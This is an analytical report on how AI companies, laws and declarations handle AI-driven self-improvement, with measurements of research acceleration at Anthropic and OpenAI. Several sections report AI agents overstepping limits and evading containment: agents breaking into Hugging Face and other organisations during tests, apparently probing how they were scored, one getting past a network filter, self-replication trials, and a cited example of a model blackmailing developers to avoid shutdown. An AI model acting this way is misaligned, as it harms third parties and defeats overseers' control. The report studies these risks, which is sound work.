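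One of Anthropic's reasons was that the thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, as *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports. Another was competition. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its chief executive expanded on this view in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called a general pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

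Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included version 3 in a list of Anthropic's actions that worried him. He described the new policy as abandoning commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not provide enough assurance about the risks. Amodei answered with his own list, which included a delay to an earlier model and strict filters on biological information. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, reproduces Calvin's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and accepts that the measures Amodei listed had cost the company a good deal.

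The Opus 4.6 announcement supports Anthropic's claim about ambiguity, since the company was already struggling to apply its own threshold. But ambiguity is a better reason to write a clearer test or appoint an outside judge than to remove the consequence. The argument about competition does explain the removal, because if a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the world may get the same systems with fewer safeguards. But any competitor can make the same argument, so a company that accepts it will find it hard to slow down when doing so matters most.

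The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which made no exception for a company without a lead over its competitors. Anthropic could argue that it has only changed which risks it considers intolerable, and nobody could prove it wrong because each company sets its own thresholds.

In April, version 3.1 stated more clearly that Anthropic was free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as it always had been. But the company was no longer obliged to pause, and that obligation had mattered because it would have applied even when a pause was expensive.

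### Three pauses in the summer and autumn

Companies paused some model development in 2026, at first for reasons other than AI doing their research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, gives two causes: a July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves by trial and error) for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring increased the computing power required by about 20%, and that OpenAI had begun to revise its Preparedness Framework.

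Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The company reported in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber tests and had paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped work again in September, this time more broadly. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. It said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but gave no date. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*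 described these decisions and the company's requirement for safety cases.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attributed any of these three pauses to a threshold for automated research. A Critical cyber threshold contributed to OpenAI's first pause, and the other two followed containment failures. The pauses show that leading companies can stop valuable training at short notice, which sceptics of a slowdown might have doubted. They are weaker evidence that companies would stop solely because research was speeding up, since a break-in is an obvious event with victims, while an acceleration may not become visible until months later.

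### Anthropic reaches its research threshold

Anthropic acknowledged this problem when it applied to sell shares to the public. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In a revision on 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic also said in the revision that it might soon reach its research threshold. At the time, the company did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

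On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a further revision that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers.

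Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the research is heading. The policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. This is sensible, because the research behind faster progress is over by the time a benchmark shows it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had seen Anthropic's confidential figures and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

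A judgement based on expectations is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It prevented METR from publishing some material, including these forecasts, saying the material could help competitors. The first time a company declared that a threshold for automated research had been met, it did so in a document for investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

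Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the October filing that the company would not slow down on its own. He also noted that Anthropic's central business plan was to close the self-improvement loop, and that it expected to lose to rivals if it failed to do so.

About a month later Anthropic did slow down on its own. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company moved the start of the model's main training run from November to January to improve security and alignment. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps towards principles he wanted in law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Of the pauses so far, this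 one is the most closely linked to automated research, but Anthropic did not attribute the delay to meeting its threshold.

The 14-day wait is the more unusual measure because it restricts internal use. How much it slows the loop depends on the loop's speed. In the central case that Chan and colleagues calculated, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and the sixth about 35 days. If Anthropic built one new model for each doubling, the wait would lengthen the first by about 10% and the sixth by 40%. A fixed wait therefore has little effect now but would slow an explosion considerably, provided that the company still kept to it when waiting became a greater sacrifice.

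### What the law requires

The policies described so far are voluntary, as is the White House accord of September 2026, in which six technology companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. Anthropic had already agreed to host embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access similar to an employee's, and Amodei credits the accord with encouraging other companies to accept them. The European Union and California have binding rules, but neither sets a threshold for automated AI research or requires companies to get permission for it.

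The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, test their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models as a possible source of such risks. The preamble helps courts interpret the Act but creates no duties.

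Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act. The code requires them to assess the risk of loss of control. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market and exempts research and development done before a model reaches that market. A company that used a model only to build the next one could argue that most of the Act's duties did not yet apply.

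California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, addresses internal use more directly. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally and from models that get around human oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that escapes its developer's control and causes mass casualties or very large losses, but faster research alone does not meet the definition.

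Developers must also follow the framework they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but only while they remain in the framework. A developer can change the text if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the legal document. One of Calvin's complaints is that Anthropic wrote, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which refers to frontier safety laws and defines systemic risk to include severe harm from the development and use of its models as well as their deployment. That definition is broad enough to cover automated research, but it does not commit OpenAI to any particular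 safeguard.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended from a stricter version to follow California's approach. It too relies on developers to write their own safety frameworks.

Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that the company's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's policy could eventually need to become widely mandated standards, with a role for outside auditors, governments or international bodies. OpenAI's position on fully autonomous self-improvement also goes beyond its framework. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that this is not happening and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". Under the Critical rule, OpenAI decides when that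 condition holds. In the later statement, it wrote that the decision must also depend on "informed democratic choices", but no law yet gives the public a way to make them.

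## 2024 to 2026: what was measured about AI-led research and loss of control

The Beijing scientists proposed their red line in March 2024, and ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* that October. Both groups based their arguments on what AI might soon be able to do, because researchers had done little to measure its ability to do AI research. Most of the measurements came later, and the largest figures date from 2026.

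### Early tests of research skill

In November 2024, a month after *A Narrow Path*, METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven tasks like those engineers do at an AI laboratory, such as making training code run faster or predicting how the best settings change as a model grows. METR compared 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts with attempts by AI agents. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but with eight hours the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

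The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, so they found the easy gains early. One wrote a faster program for a graphics chip than any of the experts did. The experts gained much more from extra time, which suggests that they were better at building on earlier attempts. Since real research projects last weeks or months, the results at eight and 32 hours were more relevant. RE-Bench also supplies a goal and a score, whereas a researcher often has to choose both. In late 2024, campaigners could have cited the two-hour result as a warning, and sceptics the 32-hour result as a sign that there was still time.

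Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues combined RE-Bench with other tasks to measure a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 it was about 50 minutes for leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. By June 2026 Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months, equivalent to eightfold growth a year, and the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. METR had too few longer tasks to give more than a lower bound of 16 hours for the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview.

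In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system it had already used to improve its own computing. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper that applies the system to mathematics, explains how it works. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model changes some of the better ones, an automatic test scores the new versions, and the process repeats. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems that do science, lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and code for multiplying matrices among AlphaEvolve's uses.

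Google reported that AlphaEvolve, which ran on its Gemini models, found faster matrix code that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. In a three-month training run, that saves less than a day. *A Narrow Path* would probably have forbidden this work, since AI found the improvement. The Beijing red line would have allowed it, because engineers set the problem and decided whether to use the result.

AlphaEvolve also needs an automatic test of success, which its user typically provides. Many research questions are expensive to test, such as which of two training methods will work better on a model a hundred times larger.

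The organisers of the Global Call, FLI, and Scher and colleagues could draw on these results when they published their proposals in autumn 2025. The results fit Scher and colleagues' judgement in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable of automating much of AI development.

### Anthropic's own figures, June 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark in June 2026, reported much larger numbers. They used "recursive self-improvement" to mean only the fully autonomous kind, and said that Anthropic had not reached it. But by May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledged that this figure almost certainly overstated the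 productivity gain, since it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what the eightfold increase meant for a researcher's total output. He assumed that each line of code was as good as a line from before 2025, and every economic model he used then showed output more than doubling. The assumption is doubtful because Anthropic reported that its staff now had Claude do jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, such as fixing long-postponed faults, and such code may add little to research. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion, and only Claude had checked his mathematics.

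Anthropic also gives each new model the same piece of code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The multiple depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warned against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Google's 1% may better indicate how little remains to be gained from code that good engineers have already worked on, although that figure was a year older and came from one improvement.

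The result that most resembled research came from an Anthropic experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers and a group of Claude agents each tried to raise the strong model's performance from the weak model's level to the level it reached when trained on correct answers. The researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. If the researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents had ten times as many hours. The agents designed all their experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

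Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It took 129 moments when one of its researchers was about to follow an unproductive path, and asked several models what they would do instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when people went wrong. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. The models were getting better at spotting researchers' mistakes, but this does not mean that they could replace researchers.

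People were also becoming the bottleneck in code review, because Claude wrote code faster than Anthropic's engineers could check it. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks left to people limit progress in the same way.

All these figures came from Anthropic, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited them. Some of the tests of Claude used Claude as the grader. Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune that Anthropic was preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to make its technology look powerful. Anthropic also published the less flattering results, including the 20% figure.

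### How much faster researchers work

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, but found it plausible that many of its technical staff did their core work several times faster.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, explains what the claim in its title would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical employees could instead work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and coding. Redwood considered a gain that large very unlikely.

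A wider survey, which METR (2026) reported in May, gave smaller numbers. The median respondent said AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. The gain in value could be smaller than the gain in speed because someone who can do a task in a third of the time may use the tool for less important tasks. METR gave reasons to doubt even these answers.

In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the trial remains good evidence that people can misjudge how much the tools help them.

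Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI could do all of it.

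### Conflicting signs, July to September 2026

In July, Kirgis and colleagues published a less favourable result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

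Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may be demanding judges of work on their own questions. But this study was a harder test than Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, because its agents had to produce research that experts would accept rather than raise a score. The difference in outcomes supports the view that AI was much better at carrying out research than at judging what made it worth doing.

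The companies sounded more confident in September. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still directed the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

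In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, technology writer Ramez Naam examined OpenAI's data and interpreted the results on real research tasks as showing no improvement. His reading is compatible with the announcement, because a system can be good enough to count as an intern even if each new model does no better on the problems researchers face. If Naam is right, the benchmark scores of OpenAI's models rose much faster than their ability to do research.

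By contrast, Anthropic's new index put the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Benjamin Todd extrapolated the index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. Mowshowitz quotes the forecast with approval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The forecast extends more than a year ahead from six months of data, and the tasks that Claude does not yet lead may well be the hardest.

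By a rough calculation, if the index's 26% had been a share of researchers' time and Claude had done that work instantly, research could have gone at most 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would still have taken as long as before. Any larger acceleration must have come mainly from AI assistance with work that people still led.

The Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a September paper by more than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's Pachocki. In some of their tentative extrapolations, AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The paper shows that serious researchers inside and outside the companies expected such automation soon, but it is a forecast, and a trend in well-specified tasks may not carry over to the open-ended kind that the agents failed at in July.

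### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated 5 November, contains the most thorough measurement so far. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency, records of computing power and staff numbers, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

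METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR considered this along with its other evidence and judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate applied only to well-specified tasks, and METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

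*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals. A comparison within one company may also make a few good models look like a lasting change.

Unreleased models account for some of the acceleration. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, whose training finished between July and October. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. The internal models make that argument much harder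 to defend, but outsiders cannot test them.

METR also cautioned that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI had warned that an earlier acceleration in several industry measures might not extend to tasks that are hard to verify. That acceleration seemed to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A better method can therefore speed up progress even if AI didn't do the research behind it.

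#### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace of progress went from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

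Anthropic's employees mostly used AI as an assistant. METR heard that fully autonomous contributions were still secondary, but it saw signs that they would soon become more important. In informal Slack polls, employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, they had estimated about half that. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

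METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

#### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material included the report's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say how much they depended on redacted evidence, but readers cannot check whether that evidence supports them.

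ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers a roadmap. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but a weaker one against showing them to a regulator or a second group of evaluators, who could check METR's conclusions without helping a rival.

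METR takes no payment for these assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that donations fund it. But METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. METR depends on the companies' goodwill to do this work, so it has some reason to avoid offending them.

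There is little sign that this softened the findings. The judgement that Anthropic might have crossed its threshold by mid-July comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that risk report. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

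The result was also larger than some researchers had expected. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Because the evaluators did not expect the result, it is less likely to reflect confirmation bias, though they still disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

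### What a doubling means for the growth model

The doubling is not a direct test of r, the returns to research effort in the growth model. METR measured whether progress had sped up at Anthropic, where staff still direct the research and computing power has kept growing. The growth model concerns whether progress would keep speeding up if AI did all the research on fixed hardware.

The index also counts progress from every source, including larger training runs. If growth in computation had supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and still supplied the same amount, software progress would have had to triple for the total to double. The effect of AI on software research could therefore be larger than the headline figure.

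The staff polls allow a rough check on λ, which measures how much extra research effort speeds up growth. If effort had really risen by a factor of 12, a λ of 0.5 would make growth 3.5 times as fast, and the average of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues used would make it more than 30 times as fast. METR found that growth was about twice as fast. Most of the difference probably comes from employees overestimating their gains. But extra effort may also speed up growth much less than that average implies, perhaps because researchers still have to wait for computing power for their experiments.

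In September 2026, Cunningham and co-authors concluded that the feedback loops in AI research were too weak to sustain themselves. METR's doubling is consistent with this. If k, in Yudkowsky's terms, were 0.5, each improvement in AI would lead to a further improvement half as large. One unit of progress by people would then produce another half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, for a total of two units. Feedback would double the pace of progress but raise it no further, and progress would die away if people stopped contributing. With k at one or above, the loop would keep going without them.

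In its first year, a loop that will level off can look the same as one that will not. Continued acceleration at a company whose computing power had stopped growing would be much better evidence that r is above one. Signs that each new model increases the pace by more than the last one did would also be much better evidence, if they appeared in open-ended research as well as on benchmarks.

For the texts whose restrictions depend on whether a human approved the work, the cause of the speed-up matters more than its exact size. If METR is right, most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people who still made the decisions. The Beijing red line would have allowed nearly all of this work, and ControlAI's draft bill would have exempted it from the ban on automated research wherever someone had approved each stage in advance.

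### Copying and escape

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a December 2024 paper from researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that two freely downloadable models had made working copies of themselves, Meta's in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. Critics replied that the researchers had told the models to do this and had given them the tools and access they needed. The models copied themselves within a prepared setting, which is much easier than obtaining new computers or getting past a company's security.

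In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested a wider range of the skills needed for self-replication, using 20 groups of tasks and giving each model ten attempts. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 groups, and in nine when tested on only the hardest versions. The institute concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. In December 2025, it reported success rates of about 60% in its replication tests, up from 5% in 2023. The tests were controlled and simplified, so these figures do not measure the chance of a real escape.

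Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations since April during misconfigured tests, and that a malicious software package from one of them had run on 15 systems. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites over the summer, and the breach of OpenAI's network filter followed on 20 September.

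Neither company has said how many comparable runs went as planned, so outsiders can't calculate how often this happens. In simulations run by the AI Security Institute with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The released model has those safeguards, so the 29.2% figure overstates the danger from ordinary use.

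None of these incidents involved a model building its successor. They are most relevant to ControlAI's second condition, which forbids AI that can break out of its environment, and to the Beijing line about cyberattacks. They also matter for automated research, because a laboratory that gives agents more work has more of them running on its own systems. Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident and on patterns of agent risk across the industry.

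### The evidence available when each text appeared

| Text | Date | Main evidence on AI-led research by then | Main evidence on copying and escape by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | March 2024 | No RE-Bench or AlphaEvolve | Testers found early GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself unaided |
| *A Narrow Path* | October 2024 | No RE-Bench or AlphaEvolve | The same |
| Global Call, FLI's statement, the draft treaty | September to November 2025 | RE-Bench, time horizons, AlphaEvolve | Fudan's trials and the AI Security Institute's first replication tests |
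| Sobel's bill | 8 September 2026 | Anthropic's June figures, the two rejected results, OpenAI's intern claim | The summer's break-ins |
| Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold | 10 November 2026 | METR's assessment | The September incidents and the simulated attacks |

The move towards prohibition began before any of these measurements of AI-led research, so they cannot explain it. ControlAI wrote the strictest rule on AI research when the best available evidence showed that GPT-4 was bad at self-replication. By the time Sobel introduced the bill, its supporters could point to real break-ins and to a company whose AI wrote most of its code. The only outside estimate of how much AI had sped up that company's research came two months later.

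## 2026: declarations and appeals to forbid or limit self-improvement

Many other texts about advanced AI appeared in the same year as Sobel's bill and its American counterpart. A coalition of campaigners, a group of Nobel laureates, Bengio and FLI all said developers should not pursue self-improvement or should limit it. Other texts, including one from 22 government leaders, dealt with testing, coordination or the pace of development and did not mention self-improvement.

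### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

On 4 March 2026 a coalition of faith groups, unions, conservative media figures and progressive campaigners issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). They wrote it at several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to FLI's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Its 33 principles also deal with child safety, jobs, privacy and company liability. FLI lists the declaration among its projects, and Aguirre, by then FLI's president, predicted that it would be a "North Star" for a growing movement. The signatories are 313 organisations and 908 people, including Bengio, Bannon, Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind.

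Under the principle headed "No Reckless Architectures", AI systems "must not be designed so that they can" copy themselves, "autonomously self-improve", resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The prohibition has no exception for approved projects or safety research, and no condition that would end it. But it covers only autonomous self-improvement, and the declaration does not define "autonomously". If AI agents designed a new model and a manager had to approve the training run, the company could deny that the process was autonomous.

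The rule applies to design, so a company that built a system to improve itself would break it even if the system never left the laboratory. Like Principle 22, the rule applies less clearly when the ability appears by accident, though a strict reader might argue that continuing to develop the model after discovering the ability is a design decision.

The declaration's rule on superintelligence is easier to lift because it repeats the substance of FLI's 2025 statement, including the two conditions for ending the prohibition. The two principles together would let people build superintelligence one day, but never through a system that improves itself without them. This makes sense if the main danger is that people stop making the decisions, but is harder to justify if scientists might eventually show that an autonomous process was safe as well.

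Another principle in the declaration covers some of the work that the word "autonomously" leaves out. It requires independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system, unless it is obvious that people can control the system, and the reviewers must have real authority to prohibit it. An automated laboratory might need such a review even if a manager approved every training run. On this point the declaration is stricter than the Beijing red line, because a company's own staff could not give the approval.

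In a poll of 1,004 likely voters that accompanied the declaration, 80% chose human control with strong oversight, 10% chose fast, lightly regulated development, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until it was proven safe. Neither the declaration nor the press release gives a figure for self-improvement, so the poll doesn't show what voters think of that rule. The signatures are only slightly better evidence of support for it, because each covers all 33 principles. At Asilomar, each principle had needed 90% support on its own. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, supported the "spirit" of the declaration's principles and added a statement about workers' rights.

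### The Nobel laureates' condition

In July, participants in a meeting at the Vatican adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. Its section on responsible development states that no organisation "should initiate, and no government should permit, fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without "the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt" the systems. A company without those means would break this rule by starting the process, even if it never released a model.

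The laureates wrote "fully-automated", while most other drafters wrote "autonomous". Read literally, the laureates' rule covers a laboratory where AI does all the research but a manager approves each training run, while the "No Reckless Architectures" principle does not. But the laureates did not define "fully-automated" and may have meant a process with no human involvement.

The condition is fairly easy to meet on paper, because a company must be able to monitor and stop its systems but does not have to show that they are safe or get anyone's permission. In practice, this is Principle 22 with two of the missing control measures specified. Meeting the condition honestly would take more than an off switch in the laboratory, which cannot stop a copy running on somebody else's machines. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that month had got past their isolation.

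It is also unclear who must be able to monitor and halt the process. If it is enough that the company can, a government could permit the process without checking anything. If the government must be able to do so itself, it would first have to put inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the laboratories, which would make the rule much stricter.

In the same document, the laureates wrote that an automated system should "never" make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. This prohibition has no conditions, unlike the one on self-improvement.

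They also called on governments, companies and international organisations to "enable coordinated slowdown" of frontier AI through shared mechanisms such as verification and outside evaluations. They did not specify a rate or a date. A slowdown would apply however much of the research AI had done, so it would also affect laboratories that the rule on self-improvement allows to continue.

### Volker Türk's speech and letter

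In a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called on countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to agree on red lines, backed by independent verification and "cast-iron guarantees" of safety, as reported by Katanich in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*. His two examples of AI that is "too powerful", neither of which involves self-improvement, were a system that escapes its testing environment and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off.

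The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out that the EU had already written some red lines into binding law, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. These red lines forbid certain uses of AI on people, such as social scoring. None limits what a system is capable of. Türk had such a limit in mind, and a rule on self-improvement would require one. The Next Web also notes that the Human Rights Council cannot bind states, and that the Global Call wanted an agreement by the end of 2026 but none existed with four months left.

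A week later Türk wrote to countries and AI developers. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and wrote that no company should "decide by itself which risks the world must accept". This is a direct objection to the companies' safety policies, in which each developer sets its own thresholds. He wanted the countries that host frontier companies to verify what the companies' models can do, and to require reports of serious incidents and checks on the effects on human rights. In a passage quoted by The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*, he also urged states and companies to work in multilateral forums on rules grounded in human rights law.

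Neither news report mentions self-improvement. In a paper of the same date, FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, writes that Türk asked countries to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. This is Brakel's paraphrase, and he may have added the condition about safety himself. With or without that condition, the request is for a limit, which is weaker than the ban that a phrase like "red lines" might suggest.

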